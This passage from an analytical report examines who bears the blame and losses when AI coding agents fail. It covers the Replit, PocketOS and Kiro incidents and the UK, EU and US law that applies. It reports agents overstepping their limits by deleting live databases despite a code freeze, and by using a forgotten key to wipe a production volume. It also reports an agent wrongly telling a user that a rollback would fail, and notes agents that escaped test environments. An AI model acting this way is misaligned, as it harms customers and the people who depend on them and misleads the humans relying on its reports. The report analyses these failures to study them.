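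The vendors' default retention periods do not fit this rule well. Thirty days is far too short, and even 180 days is a few days short of six months. A customer can fix this by exporting the logs or setting a longer period. If the customer does neither, it is less clear who had to act, because each party's duty covers only logs under its control, and a vendor that deletes its copy after 30 days can say that the customer could have exported one.

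The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for such uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A delay would give companies more time to prepare but would not restore logs that vendors had already deleted.

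## Who took the blame and the loss in actual failures

Companies seldom publish their logs, so outsiders mostly learn about agent failures from the people harmed and the companies they blame. Three failures in 2025 and 2026 led to enough public statements to compare. A Replit agent deleted a customer's live database, a Cursor agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company, and part of AWS failed after Amazon's Kiro agent reportedly deleted the system it was working on.

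### Replit and the ignored code freeze

Replit sells a platform where people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

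The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the agent, with no technical lock behind it. *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* (tessl, 2025) explained that applications on Replit used a single database for both development and live customer data. This design gave the agent easy access to the live data, even if Lemkin told it to leave that data alone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", wrote that it "should never be possible", and did not blame Lemkin. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, this change was due to reach all users within weeks, without their having to do anything. Replit now tells customers that once they publish an application, later changes in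 development do not directly modify its live data. Masad also announced better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data after the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, whereas Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit. Either way, the agent was wrong, and a customer who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's statement, but that the deletion would still have happened.

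Lemkin lost time, and Replit promised him a refund. A refund normally returns only what the customer paid for the product, which may be far less than the data was worth. Lemkin recovered the data, so the question of whether Replit would have paid for the lost data never arose.

### PocketOS and the forgotten key

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, it lost its live database in nine seconds. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

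The failure involved four companies. Cursor supplied the coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway, the cloud host that stored the data. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a password or key did not match. It searched for another key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete stored data. The agent, apparently trying to fix the mismatch, sent Railway one command to delete a storage volume, which held the live database.

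Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off discussing the model's share of the responsibility until a later post. He complained that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, yet its agent broke both Cursor's general rules and PocketOS's own written ones. He also cited a December 2025 incident in which, he wrote, a Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug after an agent kept running commands against a user's explicit order.

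Cursor told users in May 2026 that terminal commands needed their approval by default, and warned them never to use the mode that skips all checks. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had changed that default, or whether a prompt appeared and somebody approved it. If PocketOS had turned approval off, Cursor has a good defense. If a person approved the command, what the prompt showed matters, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. If the default was on and no prompt appeared, Cursor's safeguard failed.

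Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it after the event in answer to an accusing question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* noted that such systems generate text from patterns and can be sycophantic. A record of permissions would have been more useful.

Railway's part is better documented because both sides described it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's own blog, Abdelwahab confirmed that a deletion command sent through the programming interface took effect immediately and had no undo. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had therefore built the safeguard but had not applied it to the interface that software uses.

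On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the command deletes data permanently and that the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion applies only in the dashboard. A customer could have learned this by reading Railway's documentation closely, though few people would expect the same action to be reversible in one place and permanent in another.

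Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower keys and that PocketOS's key had the widest access available, but conceded that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Even by Railway's account, the product's design encouraged the customer's mistake.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the command had destroyed them, because Railway kept them in the same volume. He restored his service from a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, two days after the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's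 entire database*).

By then, car rental companies and their renters had borne much of the loss. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their schedules from payment records, calendars and emails. The companies had not chosen Cursor or Railway, and the renters had probably never heard of PocketOS. Crane contacted lawyers, but neither Abdelwahab nor Leib mentions any payment to PocketOS or its customers.

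Cooper said the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a key that allowed everything, which had called an old interface that lacked the delay. Cooper thus blamed the customer's agent and key before mentioning Railway's own omission. Leib's article wrongly described Cursor as Railway's product. When a failure involves four companies, even a careful reader of the news may blame the wrong one.

### Kiro and "user error"

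In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times later reported that Amazon's engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relayed the central allegation, from unnamed sources, that Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create" the environment.

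Amazon rejected this account and attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second incident.

The two accounts are more compatible than the denial suggests. Amazon did not address whether Kiro had deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also described a problem with permissions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarised them as saying that the AI tools had the same permissions as staff, but that the tools' work did not go through the approval that staff's work usually needed. A role with too much access explains how the deletion was possible, but not why anyone or anything chose to delete a working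 system. Amazon's comparison with other tools leaves that question open, because an engineer with the same access might have made a smaller change.

An AWS spokesperson also said that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default and that users configure what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. This is close to what critics of vendor safeguards predict, since the company could treat the failure as the user's because a prompt existed. But it is unclear from the public statements whether an engineer approved the deletion, had switched the prompts off, or had received a role that somebody else configured badly. "User error" could describe any of these, and in the last case the person using Kiro may have done nothing wrong.

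Amazon was both vendor and customer here, so no company had to compensate another. Amazon blamed access controls, which protected the reputation of a product it sells but somewhat damaged the reputation of its own engineers. That resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although Amazon did not publicly name anyone, and there is no evidence that it punished anyone.

### What the companies changed

| | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
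|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Deleted a live database during a freeze | Reportedly deleted and re-created a live environment; Amazon blames access controls | Deleted a live database while working on a test system |
| Safeguards in place | The customer's instruction to change nothing | Requests for authorisation, and access controls | Written rules, approval of terminal commands, and a 48-hour undo in Railway's dashboard |
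| On by default? | No separation of test and live data | Authorisation was on; the role had too much access | Approval was on in Cursor; the undo did not cover commands from software |
| Who blamed whom | Replit blamed its own product | Amazon blamed user error | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway blamed the agent, the key and its own old interface |
| Known loss | Lemkin's time; he recovered the data | 13 hours without one service | Two days of disruption for PocketOS and its customers |
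| What changed | Separate databases for everyone | Peer review for access to live systems | A 48-hour undo for all deletions |

Replit's actions matched its words, since it accepted the fault and changed the default for every customer. Railway was less consistent. Cooper listed the agent and its key first among the causes, but Railway mainly repaired its own interface. Within four days of the deletion, it had extended the 48-hour undo to commands from software and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make it clearer what access each key grants.

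A repair should not be treated as an admission of fault, because that would discourage companies from making repairs. Cooper also said that Railway was already working on its improvements before the incident. But Railway already offered the undo in its dashboard and needed only days to extend it, so the safer default was probably easy to provide. Replit and Snowflake also moved quickly once a failure had become public. By the earlier test, these quick changes are signs that the vendors had passed over safer designs they could reasonably have supplied.

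The new undo would have helped PocketOS a great deal. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so he might have lost minutes of service instead of a weekend. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. An undo works even if nobody is paying attention when the command runs, but it fails if nobody misses the data for 48 hours, which could easily happen with last year's tax records.

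Railway also advertised a feature called Guardrails, which administrators can turn on. At the time, it offered two restrictions, both on opening a project to public internet traffic. Neither would have stopped the deletion of the database.

Amazon's main announced change, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, fits its diagnosis. The company changed how its own engineers work but announced no change to Kiro's defaults. A second reviewer may well help, because requests for access to live systems are presumably rarer than an agent's prompts and colleagues have more reason to read them. Outside customers of Kiro would have to introduce peer review themselves, and Amazon evidently made it compulsory for its own staff only after an outage.

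Cursor changed its defaults a few weeks after the PocketOS deletion, without linking the two. According to the changelog in Cursor's *Run Modes*, it stopped offering new users a mode called "Ask Every Time" on 22 May 2026, although they can still recreate it, and made automated review the recommended default on 29 May. A deletion like Crane's would now probably reach the reviewing model, because the command has to contact Railway's server, which Cursor's sandbox does not allow by default. The model might still assess the command wrongly. If it blocks the command and the agent persists, the user gets a prompt.

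In October, Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the current project. This could keep an agent from finding a forgotten key stored elsewhere on the machine. The setting is off unless a user or administrator turns it on.

These repairs mostly restrict what an agent can reach or make its damage reversible. The companies seem to have had limited confidence in asking users to read more carefully, which is consistent with the poor results of confirmation prompts in experiments.

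### What three failures cannot establish

Lemkin and Crane both had an audience. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, and Railway found his data soon after its chief executive took up the case. Before that, Crane had waited over 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April was told that the deletion was permanent. That case and Crane's may have differed technically, but a customer with no following could reasonably worry about getting a slower or less helpful answer.

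Dramatic losses are also more likely to become public than blocked deletions or small mistaken refunds. These cases therefore cannot show how often agents fail, safeguards work, or vendors blame their customers. They also cannot show how often vendors compensate customers, because companies can settle privately and the customer may have to keep the payment confidential. If Railway or Cursor later compensated PocketOS, the public might never know.

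Readers may also blame the user before they know the facts. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The article's subheading called it "a classic case of FAFO", slang for suffering the results of one's own recklessness, and added that Reddit agreed. This is only one headline and one set of commenters, but users who expect that reaction have a reason to stay silent, and their silence would leave careless-looking failures underreported.

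Replit supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, so it had no other supplier to blame, and it accepted the fault within days. PocketOS had built its system from several companies' products, so each supplier could blame someone else for the failures. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither article included a reply. If this pattern holds in a larger sample, a customer that buys everything from one vendor may more easily get the vendor to acknowledge a failure, though it would also depend more on that vendor.

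### Who else may pay

When the vendor pays little, the customer may try to recover the loss from its insurer. The retailer whose agent deleted the live order database lost $900,000, and its contract limits the vendor's share to $60,000. If the retailer had a policy that covered up to $500,000 (an invented figure) for lost data and interrupted business, and the vendor and insurer each paid the maximum, the retailer would still bear $340,000.

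Whether the insurer pays depends on how the policy describes the cause of the loss. A policy written for break-ins might not cover a deletion by an agent that used a key the retailer had given it, because nobody broke in. A policy for professional mistakes might cover staff errors but leave it unclear whether an agent's errors are covered too. An exclusion for losses involving AI could remove the cover altogether. The retailer should ask the insurer in writing whether its agent is covered before relying on any of these policies.

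An insurer could also make payment depend on certain safeguards, much as vendors do with their copyright indemnities. Requiring tested backups would be sensible, and the retailer could easily prove it had kept them. It would be riskier for the retailer to agree that a person must approve every deletion, because a change like Anthropic's switch to auto mode could have put a company in breach without anyone there making a decision. The retailer might also need logs from the day it bought the policy, which its vendor may no longer hold.

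Insurance does not usually move the loss back to the vendor. An insurer that pays a claim can often take over the customer's right to sue, but the contract's limits still apply. In the retailer's case, the insurer and the retailer together could recover no more than $60,000 from the vendor. The insurer would pay the rest out of its other customers' premiums.

Insurers could still influence the vendors. An insurer covering thousands of users of the same platform would see which products cause the most claims and could charge more to cover those products. But like the vendors, it would be exposed to a single faulty update that harmed many customers at once.

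The rental companies that depended on PocketOS were a step further from any payment. They had no contract with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic under which to claim, and PocketOS was a small business in the middle of a crisis. Their own insurance, if they had any, would have paid only if it covered the failure of a supplier's supplier. Although the rental companies had chosen PocketOS, they had done nothing wrong, yet they were the only ones to whom the people waiting at the rental counters could complain.

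## How far the law lets responsibility be moved

The renters waiting for cars after the PocketOS deletion could complain only to the company that had taken their booking, and regulators generally think a complaint should start there. Defenders and critics of vendors argue about how vendor and customer should divide the work and the losses, but regulators focus first on the people harmed. They hold that whoever deploys an agent is accountable to those people, regardless of the product's safeguards or the contract.

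### Who answers to outsiders

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent's conduct just as it is for an employee's, "even if someone else designed or provides the AI agent". In one of its examples, a retailer using an agent to process refunds would have to set it up to respect shoppers' rights over faulty goods, have an experienced person regularly review its exchanges with shoppers, and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected. The guidance is not legally binding, though the consumer law it explains is, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

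The CMA also wants a human in the loop who is "actively checking" the agent's decisions. An employee who clicks through 200 refunds a day between phone calls would probably do this badly. Reviewing past exchanges, as in the refund example, is more practical. The reviewer can take time over a sample and look for patterns, such as repeated failures to apply the extended returns policy.

Other British regulators take the same approach. The four regulators that issued the DRCF joint statement on personal AI agents on 30 October 2026 also wrote to ministers on 16 November, and their letter (DRCF, 2026) sets out what they expect of firms that launch such agents. The financial regulator has reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Richard Nevinson of the data protection regulator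 said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Neely's *AI agents* (2026). But that regulator also conceded that current methods of training large models make it technically hard to comply with data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected in September 2026 to companies that describe agents as if they were people. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson wants to enforce existing law before anyone writes new law, and that he thinks "audit trails tell the real story". Ferguson announced no rule requiring logs, but Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to judge cases in a way that will in practice require companies to log who authorised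 each task and within what limits.

In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) takes Ferguson's remarks to mean that whoever instructs an agent is liable for what it does. This reading fits the case where a retailer tells its agent to reject every refund request and the agent does so. It fits the deleted order database less well, because the programmer asked the agent to clear out old test orders and the agent did something else. Ferguson described a tool that follows instructions, but in many of the disputed cases the agent did not follow them.

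Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, also keeps people and organisations accountable for what their agents do. It covers how oversight fails in more detail than the others. IMDA warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much and advises organisations to check that their human oversight still works. It also recommends that they set out the duties of outside suppliers in their contracts.

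The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

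The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information but took no action. But the same reasoning easily applies to a refund agent. If a retailer's agent promises a shopper £35, the retailer will have trouble arguing that the agent, rather than the retailer, made the promise.

Moffatt did not need to know who had built the chatbot, which is the main advantage of the regulators' view. The shopper has one obvious company to pursue, and that company has a reason to choose its vendor carefully. But the regulators' view does not settle whether the company can recover the money from the vendor. The tribunal had no reason to consider whether a supplier should share what Air Canada had to pay. The CMA advises businesses to discuss compliance with their suppliers but does not say who should pay if the supplier's model caused the breach, so a retailer could follow all this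 guidance and still pay for the vendor's entire error. ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026) reports that an earlier DRCF paper listed fragmented accountability as one of seven risk areas.

Vendors that sell directly to consumers have no business customer between them and the person harmed. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about an agent's limitations and risks, and must act on those risks. It also said that suppliers' terms should contain no "surprises" about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta made its terms fairer after the CMA intervened, although the CMA did not specify the changes. The CMA also encouraged consumers to check their permission settings regularly, which leaves them some of the work of preventing harm.

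A small retailer knows little more about its vendor's model than a consumer knows about Muse. But the rules on unfair consumer terms do not protect the retailer, because it is a business.

Financial regulation could also apply to vendors directly. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies may come under the British rules as their agents begin to arrange borrowing, payments and investments for consumers. A vendor covered by these rules would owe the regulator duties that no customer contract could remove.

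### Product liability in the EU

A vendor's disclaimer does not normally bind a shopper who never agreed to it, but the shopper still needs legal grounds to sue the vendor. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) provides them for certain kinds of harm.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It covers software, including cloud software, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

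A shopper would normally be unable to prove a defect in a vendor's model. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence and requires them to presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive limits how far safeguards and contracts can reduce a vendor's liability to an injured person. No contract term can exclude or cap that liability. The directive's explanatory recitals add that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either, so if a defective agent harms a shopper after the retailer's employee has approved the action, the vendor cannot use that approval to pay the shopper less. These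 rules come close to what critics of vendor safeguards want, at least for injured outsiders.

However, the injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation. If a consumer approves a personal agent's action and is harmed by it, the vendor could cite the approval as evidence of fault.

The directive covers a narrow range of harm. People can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they do not use professionally. Financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough by itself. If the retailer also printed customers' photographs on mugs, and a fault in the platform made its agent delete the only copies of a shopper's family pictures, the shopper could claim the cost of recovering them, and perhaps compensation for distress if national law allows it. A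 shopper who lost £35 through a wrong refund decision could not claim under the directive.

Nor could the retailer, when its order database disappears. Only human beings can claim, and the retailer used the data for business.

A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the owner of the photographs could sue both the retailer, as the maker of the agent, and the vendor, as the maker of a defective component. Each could have to pay the full amount. National law and their contract mostly determine how the two companies split the cost. The vendor's liability cap and the retailer's promise to indemnify the vendor cannot be used against the shopper, but they may well affect that split.

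The start date will probably cause disputes too. A platform that went on sale in 2025 would normally remain under the previous directive of 1985, which did not clearly cover software. But vendors constantly change their products, so lawyers are likely to argue about when an updated agent counts as a new product.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act splits the task of preventing harm between the provider that supplies the system and the deployer that uses it. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the same date for the high-risk requirements to take full effect.

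| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that explain the system's accuracy, limitations, known risks and oversight measures |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively, overrule it and stop it |
| 25 | A company that rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or adapts another system to a high-risk use | The provider's duties, in place of the original provider |
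| 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions, monitoring the system, and assigning oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support |

Article 14 also deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can "remain aware" of this tendency. Laws rarely make a supplier responsible for a weakness in how people use its product, and critics such as Elish and Green could welcome this requirement.

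Green's review and the surveys of developers both give reason to doubt, though, that awareness of automation bias makes people check more carefully. A provider could display a warning about it and change nobody's behaviour. The rest of Article 14 is more demanding. It requires a design that people can oversee effectively and whose output they can interpret correctly. A prompt that showed only an applicant's name and a "reject" button would be hard to defend under that standard. Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the skill and authority to disagree with the system.

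This split works well if the retailer buys a finished hiring product. If it builds its own hiring agent on a general platform, Article 25 can make the retailer the provider, because it has adapted a general system to a high-risk use. The retailer would then have to write the instructions, design the oversight and deal with automation bias in its own staff. The platform vendor must normally still supply the information and technical access the retailer needs, but the vendor can avoid much of that duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on technical help. It is unclear how far that rule would help a retailer that had ignored the vendor's prohibition.

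The Act is enforced mainly through regulators' fines, and it gives a rejected applicant no general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a companion law on civil liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. Applicants therefore have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### Suing vendors in the United States

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when someone claims that AI harmed them. It bars any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the retailer, the vendor and the company that trained the model.

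The law does not make any of them automatically liable. The injured person still has to establish a valid claim, and each defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or point to another party's fault. The vendor can argue, for example, that the retailer gave its agent too much access or that an employee approved the action. Because AB 316 stops companies from blaming the machine, it may even give them more reason to blame a person. What the employee saw on the screen would then be important evidence.

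AB 316 removes a defence, but the claimant must still prove every element of the claim. In Senate subcommittee testimony reported by Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that American hacking statutes fit agents badly because they require a person to act intentionally. If the retailer's agent found a forgotten key and used it to enter another company's system, a claimant relying on one of these statutes would still have to prove that someone had intended this.

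*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether people can sue a vendor directly when its customers make the final decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination. Workday argued that it only supplied software.

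In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. The complaint alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet or an email program, whose supplier takes no part in hiring. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies that it discriminated, and neither ruling decided whether it had.

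If the theory succeeds, vendors will be more exposed to liability when their products make more of the decisions, much as CoSAI's framework proposes. But Lin's reasoning depends on American employment laws that cover employers' agents as well as employers, so it doesn't directly help a shopper whose parcel was misdirected or a retailer whose database was emptied.

The FTC's position on vendors is less settled than Ferguson's remark about tools suggests. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a penalty against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he did not think the law made developers responsible for what others might do with a general tool. The FTC cancelled that penalty after he became chairman. But in September 2026 it opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR, reportedly about their safety controls and agents that had escaped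 from test environments. Ferguson seems more willing to act against a vendor for what its own agents do than for how customers misuse its product.

### Contracts between businesses

Courts protect businesses from a bad bargain less than they protect consumers. In Britain, the main protection businesses have is the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. If a business contracts on the other side's standard terms, the other side can use a clause to exclude or limit its liability for breach only if the clause is reasonable. The same test applies to clauses that limit liability for financial loss or property damage caused by negligence. No clause can exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury.

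The party relying on the clause has to prove that the clause was reasonable, given what the parties knew or should have known when they made the contract. Courts consider the parties' bargaining strength, whether the customer knew of the term, and whether the customer could have bought elsewhere on better terms. For a cap, they also consider what resources the supplier had to meet a claim and whether it could have insured itself. A supplier that sets a cap too low can lose its protection altogether, because courts do not replace an unreasonable cap with a fairer one.

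Two disputes over business software illustrate the range. In *St Albans v. ICL*, a council bought a system to administer a local tax. A software error overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000, although the company was insured for £50 million. The trial court held that the cap was unreasonable, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 1996.

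*Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001) had the opposite outcome. Watford, a mail-order company, claimed about £5.5 million over a failed business system. The contract excluded indirect losses and capped liability at the price paid, roughly £105,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the terms because the parties were experienced, had comparable bargaining power and had negotiated. Watford also used similar exclusions in its own contracts with customers.

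A court could reasonably decide for either the invented retailer or the vendor. Like the council, the retailer had a weak bargaining position, but its line of business resembles Watford's. It clicked to accept terms it could not realistically change, and the other large vendors offered much the same terms. The vendor would argue that no insurer would cover the whole cost of a faulty update, and that the retailer had no backup.

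The Act also has gaps. Its reasonableness test does not apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. A vendor can usually avoid the Act by choosing foreign law, unless avoiding the Act was its main reason for that choice. The main tests also do not cover the parts of a contract that license intellectual property, which software contracts often include. A vendor could also argue that a clause making the customer responsible for an agent's actions only defines each side's duties and excludes no liability. Courts look at a clause's practical effect, so this argument may fail, but the retailer would have to pay lawyers to contest it.

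Under California law, businesses have fewer grounds to challenge a cap on damages. The state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach. To avoid a cap, a retailer would therefore need evidence that the vendor harmed it wilfully, and a faulty classifier alone would not be enough.

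### When a confirmation step removes a right

Confirmation prompts usually matter in law as evidence of who knew what. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by every American state except New York, a prompt can directly change a person's rights.

Section 10 covers a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system, which the Act calls an "electronic agent". Suppose a shopper in Ohio means to order one kettle from a retailer's sales agent but types 11. The agent accepts the order without showing a summary and charges $440. The shopper can undo the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, the shopper must tell the retailer promptly after discovering the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the kettles, and not have used or benefited from them.

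Now suppose the agent had asked, "Order 11 kettles for $440?" and the shopper had clicked "yes" without reading. The shopper would probably lose the special right to undo the order, because section 10 depends on whether the person had an opportunity to correct the error, not whether they noticed it. The shopper could still try to undo the order under the ordinary law of mistake, but that is usually harder.

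The parties cannot remove this right by agreement. Even if the retailer wrote "all orders are final" in its terms, the shopper could still undo the order. However, the shopper's claim would fail if the retailer had provided a single well-placed button.

The rule seems fair for someone buying a kettle, who has one order to check, can see the quantity and price on the screen, and is spending their own money. These conditions are better than those in Yan's experiment, and far better than those of an employee with 200 refunds to approve. But a court could also decide that a confusing summary gave the shopper no real opportunity to correct the error, and it should do so if the button concealed the quantity.

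Section 10 is a poor model for prompts that vendors show to their customers' staff. It protects individuals who make their own mistakes when dealing with somebody else's system, whereas the retailer's programmer gave a reasonable instruction and the agent made the mistake. Section 10 also doesn't settle what would happen if the shopper sent a personal AI agent to buy the kettle, and that agent ordered 11 and confirmed the order itself. A court would have to decide whether the error was the shopper's and whether a person who never saw the prompt had an opportunity to correct it.

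Britain's Electronic Commerce Regulations of 2002 contain a similar rule. A customer can normally cancel a contract if the seller's website gave them no way to find and correct input errors before ordering.

### A harmed shopper

Suppose the retailer sells in Britain and the EU, and its agent overwrites the addresses on 2,000 orders after an employee approves what looks like a single change. The shoppers' rights depend on what they lost.

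| Harm | Claim against the retailer | Claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A parcel goes to a stranger | Strong, because in Britain goods stay at the seller's risk until they reach the consumer | Unlikely, because the loss is financial and the shopper has no contract with the vendor |
| The stranger learns what the shopper bought | Possible under data protection law | Possible if the vendor broke its own data protection duties or went beyond the retailer's instructions |
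| The agent also deletes the shopper's only copies of family photographs | Possible in the EU, because the retailer built the agent | Possible in the EU, if the platform or model was defective |

The employee's approval does not protect the retailer against claims from any of these shoppers, because an employer is generally liable for mistakes its staff make at work. The approval also would not reduce the vendor's liability for the photographs under the new directive. Most shoppers whose parcels were misdirected would ask the retailer to send the goods again. If replacing an order cost £35 on average, the total would be £70,000.

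The disclaimers, cap and indemnity in the retailer's contract would then probably leave most of the cost with the retailer, whichever company the shoppers pursued. The law would protect the shoppers fairly well, but it would do much less to ensure that the company at fault for the error paid for it.

In California, shoppers could sue both companies, and neither could use the agent's autonomy as a defense. A jury could divide the fault between the companies, based partly on what the prompt had shown, but their contract might still determine who finally paid.

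### The retailer's own database

If the agent deletes the retailer's live order database, most of these protections do not help the retailer. The regulators' rule concerns what the retailer owes to outsiders. The Product Liability Directive excludes companies and their business data, and the AI Act gives the retailer no claim for damages. AB 316 would stop the vendor from blaming the agent's autonomy, but American courts often bar a business from suing in negligence over a purely financial loss that its contract already covers.

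The Unfair Contract Terms Act is the retailer's best chance, provided English law would govern the contract even without a clause choosing it. The retailer must first prove a breach. English law normally implies a promise to perform a service with reasonable care, and the vendor's "as is" clause can remove that promise only if the clause is reasonable. If the classifier approved the deletion against the vendor's own rules, the retailer could argue that the vendor failed to take reasonable care, although one error by a generally accurate classifier would not prove that failure.

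The loss was $900,000, including $500,000 in lost profit. The table covers a case in which the retailer proves a breach and the cost of rebuilding its records counts as a recoverable loss.

| What the court decides | Most the retailer recovers |
|---|---|
| The $60,000 cap is reasonable | $60,000 |
| The cap is unreasonable, but the exclusion of lost profit is reasonable | $400,000 |
| Both terms are unreasonable | $900,000 |
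| Both terms are unreasonable, but the missing backup caused most of the loss | $40,000 |

The last row is based on the earlier assumption that a nightly backup would have reduced the loss to $40,000. If the court blamed the retailer for having no backup, the retailer would recover less than the cap allowed, even after winning its argument about unfair terms.
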